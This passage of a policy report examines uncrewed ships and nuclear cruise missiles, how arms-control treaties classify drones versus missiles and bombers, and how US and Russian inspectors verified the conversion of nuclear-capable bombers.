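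The Navy nevertheless wants its medium-sized uncrewed ships to be seen. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported in October that one of the ships had left on its first deployment and that the service's second-ranking officer was promoting their value to the fleet. If opponents get used to seeing these ships without nuclear weapons, they may worry about them less. But in a crisis, a visible ship with a closed launcher also gives an opponent more to speculate about than a submarine it cannot find.

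#### Who gives the order to fire

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. For the large vessel, the Navy still planned to have people on another ship or ashore choose the target and send the firing order by radio. The vessel's equipment would then carry out the order. The vessel could navigate autonomously without contact, but it would need that order to fire.

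Only the president can authorize nuclear use, and a submarine's crew has to check that the order is genuine before firing an SLCM-N. Wolfe told Congress that the Navy was developing a nuclear fire-control system to meet the surety requirements, and Military Aerospace's *General Dynamics receives $194 million SLCM-N fire-control contract* reports one contract for that system. An uncrewed ship would need similar equipment and a way to verify the order without a crew.

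### May an uncrewed ship carry the SLCM-N?

No official document on the program assigns the SLCM-N to an uncrewed ship. Wolfe's testimony covers only Virginia-class submarines, and a U.S. Navy contract notice describes a launcher that fits inside those submarines' large payload tubes. The Pentagon's general policy, as stated in the archived instruction, also keeps nuclear weapons off all surface ships.

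These documents do not amount to a ban, however. The 2023 law told the Navy to study what it would take to deploy the missile from a Virginia-class submarine and from any "other platforms" that the Navy secretary considered appropriate. The government can also make exceptions to its general policy. It is preparing one for attack submarines, and Trump's announcement would make another for battleships.

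| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Conventional Tomahawk on crewed ships and submarines | In service |
| SLCM-N on Virginia-class submarines | Planned for 2032 to 2034 |
| SLCM-N on new battleships | Announced in December 2025 |
| Tomahawk-size missile fired from an uncrewed ship | Tested in 2021 |
| SLCM-N on an uncrewed ship | Imagined; no official plan |

Nuclear surety makes the last of these unlikely, since there would be no crew to protect the weapon. The Navy could put guards on the ship, but then it would no longer be uncrewed. By one account, the Navy dropped an earlier plan to arm its drone helicopter with a nuclear weapon because of the cost of security at sea.

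#### What an opponent could check

An opponent could not confirm from a distance that a container held only conventional missiles, because a satellite photograph would show the lid but not the contents. If the SLCM-N's canister were too wide for a Mk 70 cell, that would be good evidence that the container held no nuclear missiles, but the opponent would have to know both widths and believe that the Navy had not built an adapter.

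Radiation detectors can find a warhead at close range. In a July 1989 experiment that the Soviet government had agreed to, American scientists placed a detector on a launch tube of the cruiser Slava in the Black Sea and identified the uranium and plutonium in a cruise missile's warhead. A Soviet helicopter carrying a different detector also found the warhead from tens of meters away. Getting that close to an American missile ship in a crisis would be dangerous, and shielding might hide a warhead. A negative result would also soon be out of date, because a port crane can replace a container in less than an hour.

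The Navy could help by saying that a particular uncrewed ship had no nuclear weapons aboard, but its policy forbids this. It could still promise that uncrewed ships as a class will carry none, since the rules allow general statements. That promise would draw suspicion toward Virginia-class submarines, which everyone would already suspect and which are hard to find, whereas a similar promise about uncrewed B-21s would draw it toward crewed ones.

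A promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships would be more believable if the Navy kept those ships away from Kings Bay and Bangor and never trained anyone to load nuclear weapons on them. An opponent could watch where the ships go, but it would have to learn about the training through spying or from published budgets and manuals.

### Boarding, capture and sinking

China and Iran have already seized uncrewed American vessels. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took a US Navy underwater glider from the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. In 2022 Iranian ships seized small sailing drones twice in one week. They released the first when an American patrol ship and helicopter arrived, and returned the next two without their cameras. All of these vessels were unarmed. Saildrone, which made the sailing drones, also made the larger vessel that fired missiles in 2026.

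A missile ship would be more valuable to capture, but also riskier. Boarders who got into the container could study a Tomahawk and its electronics. A nuclear weapon inside would pose the same problem as one on a captured drone. The Navy could program the ship to scuttle itself, which would keep boarders away from the missiles for a while, but even deep water is not a permanent safeguard. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet missile submarine from nearly 5,000 meters.

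Governments may be less reluctant to attack a ship without a crew, as with drones. An uncrewed ship carrying conventional missiles would be a tempting early target in a war, and its loss need not have any nuclear significance.

Uncrewed warships could set off escalation even if no nuclear weapons were at sea. If Chinese commanders mistakenly thought that several uncrewed ships near their coast carried SLCM-Ns, they might sink the ships to prevent a nuclear strike. American leaders would see an unprovoked attack, which could start the kind of spiral that Acton describes.

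### The case for the missile and the case against it

Supporters of the SLCM-N say it would reassure allies in Asia. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe but none in Asia, and some experts interviewed for the New America study fear that South Korea or Japan might build its own weapons if it lost confidence in American protection. A missile on a submarine needs no base on allied soil, so it avoids a political fight over hosting one.

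Supporters also argue that the other limited options are too slow or too vulnerable. Bombers might have to fly from the United States. In *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N*, Trachtenberg (2026) adds that American bombers have not stood on runway alert since 1991 and face better air defenses than they used to. A submarine could already be nearby, and its missile could reach a regional target within hours.

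Critics reply that the United States already has low-yield weapons on submarines and aircraft. One interviewee asked, "How many options does the president need?" Critics also doubt that a weapon designed to stay out of sight can reassure anyone. A surface ship would be a more visible sign of commitment but easier to attack.

Supporters and critics agree that the missile would be ambiguous but disagree about the effect. One supporter called ambiguity "a feature, not a bug", because an opponent that can't rule out a nuclear response should be more careful. Critics answer that leaders in a crisis assume the worst. Some supporters add that the W76-2 could also be misread, since an opponent that sees a single Trident missile may take it for the start of a large nuclear attack.

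That comparison is fair, but it leaves out how often the United States uses each weapon. It has never fired a Trident in war, so the risk of misreading one arises only if a president orders a nuclear strike. It fires Tomahawks in almost every large air campaign. The SLCM-N might make a deliberate nuclear strike less likely to be misread, but it might also make many conventional strikes somewhat more likely to be mistaken for nuclear ones.

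#### Fewer conventional missiles

The Biden administration also objected that nuclear missiles would take up space that the Navy needs for conventional ones. Older Virginia-class submarines have two payload tubes that hold six Tomahawks each, and the newest have four more that hold seven each.

| Submarine | Tomahawks in payload tubes | Left if the SLCM-N takes one six-missile tube |
|---|---|---|
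| Older Virginia class | 12 | 6 |
| Newest Virginia class | 40 | 34 |

An older submarine would lose half of these missiles, and one of the newest would lose 15 percent. Submarines can't reload at sea, so the loss would last the whole patrol. Crews would also need time for nuclear training and inspections. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the missile and its warhead would cost $10 billion from 2023 to 2032, not counting later production or fitting the missile to submarines.

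Uncrewed ships could replace some of the conventional missiles that submarines would no longer carry. A vessel with two Mk 70 containers would hold eight Tomahawks, more than the six that a submarine gave up. But it could not hide as a submarine can, and every such vessel would add launchers whose contents an opponent might question at a time when the Navy was bringing a nuclear cruise missile back into service.

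### New America's forecasting study

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia wanted to know why experts who agree on most of the facts still disagree about the missile. They interviewed 18 nuclear specialists, asking each about 50 questions, and scored the answers on 19 variables using a five-point scale. The specialists fell into three groups. One was confident the missile would strengthen deterrence, another was more worried about escalation, and the third thought its effect would depend on circumstances.

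The researchers then ran an exercise set in the mid-2030s. Participants considered four futures, which differed in whether military technology was changing steadily or disruptively and whether other countries saw American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive.

| | Forces seen as defensive | Forces seen as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Steady technology | Missile adds little | Missile is most useful |
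| Disruptive technology | Value depends on circumstances | Missile tends to be destabilizing |

Finally, experts gave probabilities for 15 questions about events up to 2035, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, an American nuclear test and the year the missile would enter service. Two questions, on whether South Korea or Japan would obtain a nuclear weapon, were nearly identical. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia gave more weight to events that were necessary for a future or that would tightly limit governments' choices, then looked at which future the likely events fitted best. They did not combine the probabilities into a single figure for each future.

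The experts' expectations best fit a future with disruptive technology in which American forces are seen as defensive. The experts expected a large Chinese nuclear buildup and thought submarines might become easier to find. They considered explicit nuclear threats and the breakup of alliances fairly unlikely. The missile was therefore most useful in a future that they did not consider the most likely.

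The exercise is useful evidence of expert opinion but weak evidence about the missile itself. It had only 18 participants, and those assigned to the steady, offensive future came away thinking it was the most plausible one. Participants also made their forecasts before New START expired. As the exercise went on, they came to treat limited nuclear use by 2035 as more likely than not, according to a footnote.

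Nelson and Kvaratskhelia conclude that the missile's effects depend heavily on how China interprets it. They urge the government to decide early how to deploy the missile and whether to mix it with conventional weapons. A public commitment to keep the missile off uncrewed ships would be one such decision.

### New tactical weapons in 2026

The United States may soon pursue other tactical nuclear weapons besides the SLCM-N. On August 5, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed a review of American nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby said the review would examine "rationally employable, limited options" that had a chance of keeping escalation under control. He argued that a president might refuse to use larger weapons because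 the catastrophe would be out of proportion to what was at stake in the war.

The association inferred that the Pentagon would seek more types of tactical nuclear weapon. Colby and Correll confirmed that the declared policy on nuclear use would not change, but said little about whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft defense bill and recommended authorizing new air-launched and ground-launched tactical weapons.

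The US Army already fires conventional Tomahawks from Typhon, a truck-towed launcher closely related to the Navy's Mk 70. If the Army also put a ground-launched nuclear missile in Typhon, opponents would have reason to suspect the similar containers on uncrewed ships, even if that missile never went to sea. The submarine-only design of the SLCM-N's launcher would no longer reassure them. This is speculation, since the ground-launched missile was only a recommendation in a draft bill as of September 2026.

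## When a treaty cannot say whether a drone is a missile or an aircraft

Until August 2019, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty would have made the Army's ground-launched Tomahawks illegal. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that, despite its name, the treaty applied to conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft were exempt.

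Banning missiles regardless of warhead avoids the problem of warhead ambiguity, but it makes a weapon's legality depend heavily on how the treaty defines a missile. A drone that met the definition would be illegal even if it carried only small conventional weapons. Russia argued for years that armed American drones met that definition.

### How the definition fits an armed drone

The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air through "aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path". The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles that were "weapon-delivery" vehicles and had a range within its limits.

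The dispute centered on the Predator drone, a propeller-driven reconnaissance aircraft that the US Air Force began arming with Hellfire anti-tank missiles in 2000.

| Treaty condition | Armed Predator |
|---|---|
| Unmanned | Nobody aboard; a crew on the ground flies it |
| Self-propelled | Has its own engine |
| Aerodynamic lift | Flies on wings from takeoff to landing |
| Ground-launched | Takes off from a runway on land |
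| Weapon delivery | Carries Hellfires toward the target and fires them |
| Range of 500 to 5,500 km | Roughly 4,700 km |

The Predator's range can be estimated from a 1993 Pentagon memo, described in the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), that required a drone able to fly 500 miles from its launch point and stay over the target area for at least 24 hours. At about 130 kilometers an hour, such a drone would cover about 4,700 kilometers flying out, patrolling and returning. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before running out of fuel, so a Predator would have been well within the banned range.

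If either country tested or deployed one cruise missile for weapon delivery, the treaty treated every missile of that type as a weapon-delivery vehicle. The Air Force owned 16 Predators in 2000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. Under Russia's reading of the treaty, firing a Hellfire from one would have made all 16 illegal, including those that only ever carried cameras.

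Russia first raised the matter privately, by 2002 at the latest, and went public in 2014 after Washington accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. The Foreign Ministry said, in a statement quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014), that the treaty's definition "evidently" covered armed drones. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member who wrote the article, replied that Russia had not named a drone or shown that the United States had tested or deployed one for weapon delivery. The second point is weak, because Predators had been firing Hellfires in combat since 2001.

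### The American reply

In a December 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), the US State Department answered that the word "missile" in the treaty applied to one-way systems. It listed the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper as two-way, reusable drones that the treaty did not restrict. On this view, the Predator is a launch platform and the Hellfire is its delivery vehicle.

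The treaty defines a ballistic missile as "a missile that has a ballistic trajectory", but the next paragraph defines a cruise missile only as a kind of "vehicle". A Russian lawyer could argue that the negotiators chose the broader word on purpose.

The omission of "a missile that is" from the 1987 treaty's definition may have been careless. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, includes those words before "unmanned" when it restates the definition. This was 12 years before anyone armed a Predator, so the Reagan administration did not add them to protect drones. But Moscow never agreed to the message, which was an American document. The START I treaty of 1991 did include "a missile that is" in its definition of a cruise missile. American lawyers could call this a clarification of what both sides had always meant,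 while Russian lawyers could reply that the negotiators evidently knew how to add the words and had not done so in 1987.

Other parts of the INF Treaty favor the American reading. The treaty measures range from the point of launch to the "point of impact", and a drone that lands has no point of impact. The treaty also banned launchers, defined as fixed launchers or mobile mechanisms for launching a missile. If the Predator, which takes off from a runway, were a cruise missile, its runway and every other runway of the same type would arguably be banned launchers, which nobody can have intended. This argument does not apply to drones such as the Shadow, which takes off from a catapult on a trailer.

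The word "unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is aboard. The Congressional Research Service therefore seems wrong when it also suggests that drones may not be "unmanned" because pilots fly them from the ground. By that reasoning, a missile steered by radio would be crewed.

Under the usual rule of international law, states should read a treaty's words in context and in light of its purpose. The INF Treaty was meant to remove fast or hard-to-detect missiles that threatened Europe and the Soviet Union, and a slow drone with two 98-pound Hellfires has little in common with them. The American reading is therefore better overall, although Russia's is closer to the literal definition.

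### Washington's own lawyers disagreed

American practice was less consistent than the fact sheet suggests. Air & Space Magazine reports that the INF Treaty led Congress to restrict the Pentagon's joint drone office to "nonlethal" drones. In 2000, when General John Jumper decided to arm the Predator, the State Department's general counsel concluded that an armed Predator would be a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the same argument Russia later made.

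In Air Force emails collected by the National Security Archive, one officer called the opinion a potential "serious setback" because it also threatened plans for drones designed from the start for combat. Jumper urged the Air Force's chief of staff not to let it "stand or to ripen". The Air Force had planned to begin the armed tests on November 17, but Flight International reported that it suspended them while Pentagon lawyers considered the question.

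Richard Clarke, a National Security Council official who had worked at the State Department when the treaty was negotiated, argued that a cruise missile has a warhead, while the Predator was a platform with no warhead that had landing gear and was designed to return to base. The treaty's definition does not mention a warhead, but the 1988 White House message gives Clarke some support, because it explains weapon delivery as testing or deploying a missile with "any type of warhead device".

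On December 21, 2000, the Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000) approved the Predator tests and the X-45A, an experimental combat drone, as consistent with INF, START and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The released copy leaves out the legal reasoning but says that plans to put combat drones in Europe would need another review. Since the INF ban applied worldwide, this condition probably concerned the European treaty, which limited combat aircraft there. The same drone might therefore have counted as a combat aircraft under one treaty but not as a banned missile under another.

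### Drones that do not come back

One-way attack drones are the clearest case of drones that count as missiles even under the American reading. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia also builds and has launched at Ukraine in the thousands, takes off from a rack on the ground, flies on wings for well over 500 kilometers and crashes into its target with a warhead in its nose. It meets every part of the literal definition and makes a one-way trip, so Russia's ground-launched Shaheds would have been illegal under both countries' interpretations had the INF Treaty survived, even though they are called drones.

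This category dates back to at least 1988, when General Atomics, the company that later made the reusable Predator, displayed a "kamikaze" drone, also named Predator, at an air show and called it a "poor man's cruise missile". The company soon abandoned the drone, but if it had developed a version with a range over 500 kilometers for the Air Force, a ground-launched test with a warhead would have broken the treaty. The American case for the later Predator depended on that drone's design, not its name or manufacturer.

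A design can also fall between the two classes. Israel's Harop carries a built-in warhead and dives into its target, but it can fly home and land if it finds nothing to attack. An operator can also crash a Reaper into a target. The American interpretation makes sense only if "two-way" describes what the designers intended, since a drone's legal status can't sensibly change when its operators decide not to bring it back.

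### The protocol that Russia says it proposed

According to TASS's *US refused to add corrections on UCAVs to INF Treaty*, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in October 2019 that Russia had proposed adding a protocol to the INF Treaty stating that the treaty did not cover combat drones because they return to base. In Ryabkov's account, the Americans told Russia to stop "playing the fool", since everyone knew that a cruise missile has a "one-way ticket". Russia replied that it understood the difference but wanted it in writing, and the United States refused.

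The evidence for the proposal is Ryabkov's own account, which gives no date. Neither the State Department's fact sheet nor the Congressional Research Service's account of the drone dispute mentions it. If Ryabkov is right, the two governments agreed on what the rule should be and disagreed only about whether the treaty already contained it.

Washington had possible reasons to refuse a protocol exempting drones. Such a protocol might have implied that the original text covered them, and that years of Predator flights had been violations. Amendments also needed the same ratification as the treaty, which in the United States meant a Senate vote. *Saving the INF Treaty* (Mizin, 2018) suggested a simpler method. The two countries could adopt agreed definitions, as they had for an earlier missile defense treaty, and make attack drones a third category with its own rules and inspections. Russia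 would have benefited too, because its own companies were developing armed drones.

Ryabkov also said, incorrectly, that combat drones had only begun to be developed when the INF Treaty was signed. The Navy had already deployed and retired the DASH helicopter, and in December 1971 the Air Force fired a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee target drone. Neither armed drone was in service in 1987, which may be why the negotiators did not deal with them.

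The drone dispute had little to do with the end of the treaty. The United States withdrew mainly over the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile that it said could fly farther than 500 kilometers. Russia had made a counter-accusation about drones, but settling it would have left the 9M729 in place. President Trump also complained that China was free to build such missiles. In the last talks, in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The reported offer did not include drones. Both countries suspended the treaty on February 2, and it ended on August 2.

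### An uncrewed bomber under START I

The INF dispute was about whether a drone was a missile. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces, raises the opposite question of whether an uncrewed bomber is an aircraft. The answer depends on a chain of definitions in the treaty's annex, also published by the Federation of American Scientists:

1. An aircraft is a "manned machine" that flies by interacting with the air.
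2. An airplane is a powered, heavier-than-air aircraft with fixed wings.
3. A bomber is an airplane of a type equipped for bombs or air-to-surface missiles.
4. A heavy bomber is a bomber of a type that can fly more than 8,000 kilometers or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

A new bomber might have no cockpit but still take off from a runway, carry nuclear bombs, fly 10,000 kilometers and return. It would fail the first definition because it is not manned, so it could not be an airplane, a bomber or a heavy bomber. Read literally, START I would not count it toward the limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, although it would count a crewed bomber with the same wings, engines and bombs.

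START I's bans would not cover the drone either, because they apply only to aircraft, which the treaty defines as manned. The treaty prohibited nuclear weapons on aircraft with a range of 8,000 kilometers or more that were not airplanes, and on airplanes with that range that were not originally built as bombers.

The treaty's definitions rule out an airplane with nobody aboard, but the negotiators do not seem to have used their terms consistently. A separate agreed statement banned nuclear weapons on lighter-than-air aircraft, including drifting aerostats, which can fly with nobody aboard. The American commentary on the definitions, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, says the cruise missile definition distinguishes such missiles from "remotely piloted airplanes".

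#### Would it be a cruise missile?

The imagined bomber is unmanned, self-propelled and held up by its wings, so it resembles a cruise missile as START I defines one. But the treaty also requires a cruise missile to be "a missile", a word it does not define. The American commentary would exclude the bomber because it is a remotely piloted airplane. The test that Washington applied to the INF Treaty, which counts only one-way vehicles as missiles, would also exclude it.

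Calling an uncrewed nuclear bomber a cruise missile would not bring it under START I. The only cruise missiles that treaty limited were air-launched ones with ranges over 600 kilometers, and this bomber takes off from the ground. The INF Treaty would not apply either, even on Russia's reading, because its ban stopped at 5,500 kilometers and the bomber can fly farther. If START I also did not count the aircraft as a bomber because it has no crew, it could fall outside both treaties.

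The gap might extend to the bomber's own weapons. START I defined an air-launched cruise missile as one of a type that either side had tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber. If a country tested and deployed a new missile only on uncrewed bombers, the missile would meet neither condition. A single test from a crewed B-52 would bring every missile of that type under the definition.

The other side would hardly have accepted any of this. The treaty's purpose was to limit strategic weapons, and a reading based on that purpose would count an uncrewed bomber, since otherwise a country could avoid the limits by removing the crew. The dispute never arose because neither country deployed an uncrewed heavy bomber before START I expired in December 2009.

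#### A bomber that can fly either way

An optionally crewed bomber would be easier to classify if "manned" described a machine's design. A B-21 has a cockpit, so it would remain an aircraft even on a flight with nobody in it. If the word described each flight, the treaty would cover the same bomber only when it flew with a crew, which would make counting impossible.

| Bomber | Status under a literal reading of START I |
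|---|---|
| Always flies with a crew | Heavy bomber |
| Has a cockpit but can fly without a crew | Heavy bomber, if "manned" describes the design |
| Version of a crewed type built without a cockpit | Disputed |
| New type with no cockpit | Outside the definition |

The third case is disputed because START I counted bombers by type. If one airplane of a type could carry bombs, all airplanes of that type counted as bombers. An opponent would say that a pilotless B-21 belongs to the B-21 type and must count. The drone's owner could answer that the rule only determines which airplanes are treated as equipped for bombs, and that a machine without a cockpit is not an airplane.

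#### The wording for New START

New START replaced START I in 2011. An apparent American draft from the 2009 negotiations, in the State Department's *cable 09STATE88259*, kept START I's definition of a cruise missile word for word. That definition was still number 13 in an alphabetical list, which suggests that the earlier entries, including "aircraft", had also survived. The cable is evidence of what Washington proposed, but it does not establish the wording that the presidents signed in April 2010.

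If the signed text kept the word "manned", the same gap would have left an uncrewed bomber outside New START until the treaty expired in February 2026. As with Poseidon, the treaty's clause on new kinds of weapon would not have stopped the bomber's deployment.

### Drafting a better definition

A future treaty could distinguish missiles from aircraft by whether they carry a crew or whether they return after a mission. It could also limit drones above a certain range, or classify them by how they carry their weapons. Each of these rules is easy to write, but each misclassifies at least one system.

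| Test | Draft rule | Misclassified system |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | A winged weapon carrier with nobody aboard is a missile | An uncrewed B-21, separated from identical crewed bombers |
| Return | A vehicle that can land and fly again is an aircraft | The Harop, which dives into its target but can land if it finds none |
| Range | Any armed drone that can fly over 500 km counts as a cruise missile | The Predator, with its small anti-tank missiles |
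| Payload | A vehicle with a built-in warhead is a missile, and one that releases its weapon is an aircraft | A Brass Ring drone that drops its bomb and then destroys itself |

The crew rule is the worst choice for dual-capable bombers because it would let a government change a bomber's legal class without changing its capabilities. The rule would also become harder to apply as more aircraft flew both with and without crews.

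Range matters to a potential target, but it is hard to verify. In Just Security's *Russian Treaty Violations*, a former member of the American INF delegation recalls that the negotiators knew their range rule for cruise missiles might cause trouble. Engineers can trust a cruise missile after testing it to only half its maximum range, so a missile that an opponent sees fly 400 kilometers might be able to fly 800. The former negotiator expects some drones to pose the same problem. A treaty could ban a class of drones at any range, but governments would probably refuse to give up so many useful weapons. They could exchange design data instead, but this could reveal how to defeat the drones that the treaty allowed.

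In practice, both governments apparently distinguished aircraft from missiles by whether the vehicle could return. Inspectors could look for landing gear or a recovery parachute. A government might still add wheels to a cruise missile and call it an aircraft, so the rule should depend on whether the vehicle can land after using its weapon, which the Harop cannot do.

Combining return and payload would work better than using either alone. A treaty might define an aircraft as *a machine that flies on wings, with or without people aboard, and that can release its weapons, land and fly again*. Any other winged, self-propelled weapon carrier would be a cruise missile. The uncrewed B-21 and the Predator would be aircraft, while the Harop, the Shahed and the Brass Ring drone would be missiles. The treaty could class armed aircraft as bombers only above a set range, so that a Predator would not count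 toward the same limit as a B-21.

Cheap combat drones would remain difficult to classify. Some governments want drones that can land and fly again but cost little enough to lose on a first mission. Such a drone would be an aircraft under the combined definition even if its owner planned to use it once. Mizin's separate category would suit these drones better, because the treaty could limit them directly without the two sides having to agree on whether the owner expected them back. Vaddi and Acton similarly proposed a separate category for nuclear-powered torpedoes.

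## How inspectors told nuclear bombers from conventional ones

Once a treaty has defined a bomber, inspectors still have to find out what each one can carry. American and Russian inspectors did this at each other's air bases from the mid-1990s until 2020, except for just over a year between START I and New START. The American B-1B and B-52H were the hardest to check. The United States removed the nuclear capability of all its B-1Bs and some of its B-52Hs, and Russia had to judge whether those aircraft could really no longer carry nuclear weapons.

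### What each bomber counted for

START I counted bombers by the weapons they were equipped for. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one. The B-1B counted as one warhead, so Moscow wanted proof that it could not carry the cruise missiles.

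New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and a bomber converted to conventional weapons as none. The US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers. Counting actual loads, as the treaty did for missiles, would have counted every bomber as zero, even though the weapons were stored at or near the bases. The commentary justifies the low figure of one by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

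In wartime, a B-52H could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles and a B-2 up to 16 nuclear bombs, but New START counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the conversions would leave 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs and 20 B-2s. If all 66 were deployed, they would count as 66 warheads but could carry up to 1,240. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce the number of operational warheads at all.

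Converting a bomber to conventional use freed up only one of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed. It helped more with the limits on missiles and bombers, which were 700 deployed and 800 in total.

### Covers on the B-1B

A B-1B can carry weapons outside its fuselage on pylons, the brackets that hold a missile or bomb under an aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement of the United States* (2004) lists the distinguishing features that showed a B-1 was not equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles:

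- It had no large blade-shaped antenna on top of the fuselage.
- Covers blocked the five or seven joints on each side where the pylons would attach. Workers had to fix them on by "a process equivalent to welding".
- A wall inside the weapons bay remained in its original position, which left too little room for the missile.

The treaty did not define "a process equivalent to welding", which caused a dispute when the Air Force replaced some of the covers. In March 2004 the United States explained that its mechanics glued each cover to the aircraft with metal epoxy, added rivets or bolts, and painted over it. It offered to let inspectors see every B-1 at its bases, without counting this against their normal quota of visits, and promised to give notice of future changes to the covers.

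Ten years after the B-1B lost its nuclear mission, START I still counted it as a nuclear bomber because it had the equipment for nuclear bombs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statements On Heavy Bomber Attachment Joints* records assurances that extra attachment joints on the Russian Tu-95 and the American B-52H were not for nuclear cruise missiles. The American joints were for electronic instruments.

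Technicians converted the B-1B to a purely conventional bomber between 2007 and 2011. They modified the external attachment points so that nuclear pylons would not fit, cut and removed the wire bundles that armed nuclear weapons in the bays, and destroyed the pylons, according to an Air Force avionics manager quoted in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (Pawlyk, 2017).

New START then required the United States to exhibit a converted B-1B so that Russian inspectors could record its distinguishing features. After the last conversion, Russia could make one visit a year to either of the two B-1B bases, Ellsworth or Dyess, and choose up to three aircraft to check. North Korea, which called the B-1B a nuclear bomber in 2017, had no right to inspect the aircraft.

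An Air Force arms control analyst told Pawlyk that making the B-1B able to carry nuclear weapons again was possible "with money and time". An outside analyst thought the conversion would be fairly cheap and the main expense would be getting the aircraft through modern air defenses.

### Cut circuits on the B-52H

The B-52H was harder to convert convincingly because the Air Force wanted to keep part of the fleet nuclear and use the rest for conventional missions. It planned to convert 30 operational bombers and 12 in storage, according to the caption of the U.S. Air Force's *Planes over water*, and finished the first conversion in summer 2015.

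Technicians severed the circuits that armed nuclear weapons and removed the crew's pre-arming switches. They left the attachment points, because conventional weapons use them too. To make converted aircraft recognizable, the Air Force added an external fitting, which the general in charge described to Air & Space Forces Magazine as "basically going to be a box". The box only marked the bombers that the Air Force said it had converted, so an observer had to look inside to verify the conversion.

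Russia did not accept the result. TASS reported in February 2018 that the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm the conversion of 41 B-52Hs and 56 submarine launch tubes for Trident missiles. By 2021 Russia was also counting four training silos. The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit* reports that Russia concluded the United States was 101 over the limit of 800. The United States said it was in full compliance.

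Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, complained that Russia could not verify that the changes were irreversible, and said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads back on the converted systems, according to Interfax. That figure looks high, since the disputed tubes and bombers could carry about 1,270 at eight warheads per Trident and 20 per B-52H.

Under New START, a converted bomber had to be incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm this, but the conversion did not have to be irreversible. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls the treaty's rules for conversion and elimination far less demanding than those of START I. Russia had reportedly wanted cheaper procedures.

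It is less clear whether Russia had to agree to the method. An American general told Air & Space Forces Magazine before the work began that the conversion "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty". But according to the US commentary on the treaty, a country had to explain and demonstrate a new procedure if asked, and could use it in the meantime.

Vaddi and Acton consider Russia's complaint about the B-52H less serious than its complaint about submarine tubes. They think Washington would probably have made the submarine complaint too if the roles had been reversed. Russia proposed moving the converted bombers to bases with no nuclear facilities. The United States refused, and the treaty did not require the move. Vaddi and Acton read the proposal as a tacit admission that no further change to the aircraft would have satisfied Moscow.

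Russia was right that a mechanic could reconnect a circuit on a converted bomber. The United States answered that Russian inspectors could keep coming back, which was reasonable as long as the visits continued. At a base with both nuclear and converted B-52Hs, they could choose up to two converted bombers to check on each visit.

### How a visit worked, and how the visits ended

Inspectors flew into an agreed airport and, usually within four hours, named the base they wanted to see. The host then had one hour to stop any bomber from leaving the base and anyone from loading or unloading weapons. At the base, the team chose which aircraft to inspect.

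Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at a nuclear bomber, including its weapons bay, from a spot the escorts chose. The host could put soft covers over nuclear weapons as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host declared that an object on the bomber was not nuclear, it had to prove this, and could do so with a neutron detector. Inspectors placed the detector between seven centimeters and two meters from the object and took two readings. The object passed if the average was no higher than a threshold based on the natural background.

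START I visits were similar. In May 2009 a ten-member, Russian-led team spent about eight hours at Dyess examining B-1Bs and weapons storage areas, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The team looked for nuclear cruise missiles and any means of carrying them, and found the base in compliance. The *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed inspectors to have one pylon of their choice removed, but not to examine parts of a bomber's interior unrelated to its distinguishing features.

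New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year across all types of sites, and the two countries conducted more than 300 in total. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2022 Russia formally halted inspections, saying American sanctions made it too hard to take part, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Russian inspectors had not looked inside an American bomber for almost six years.

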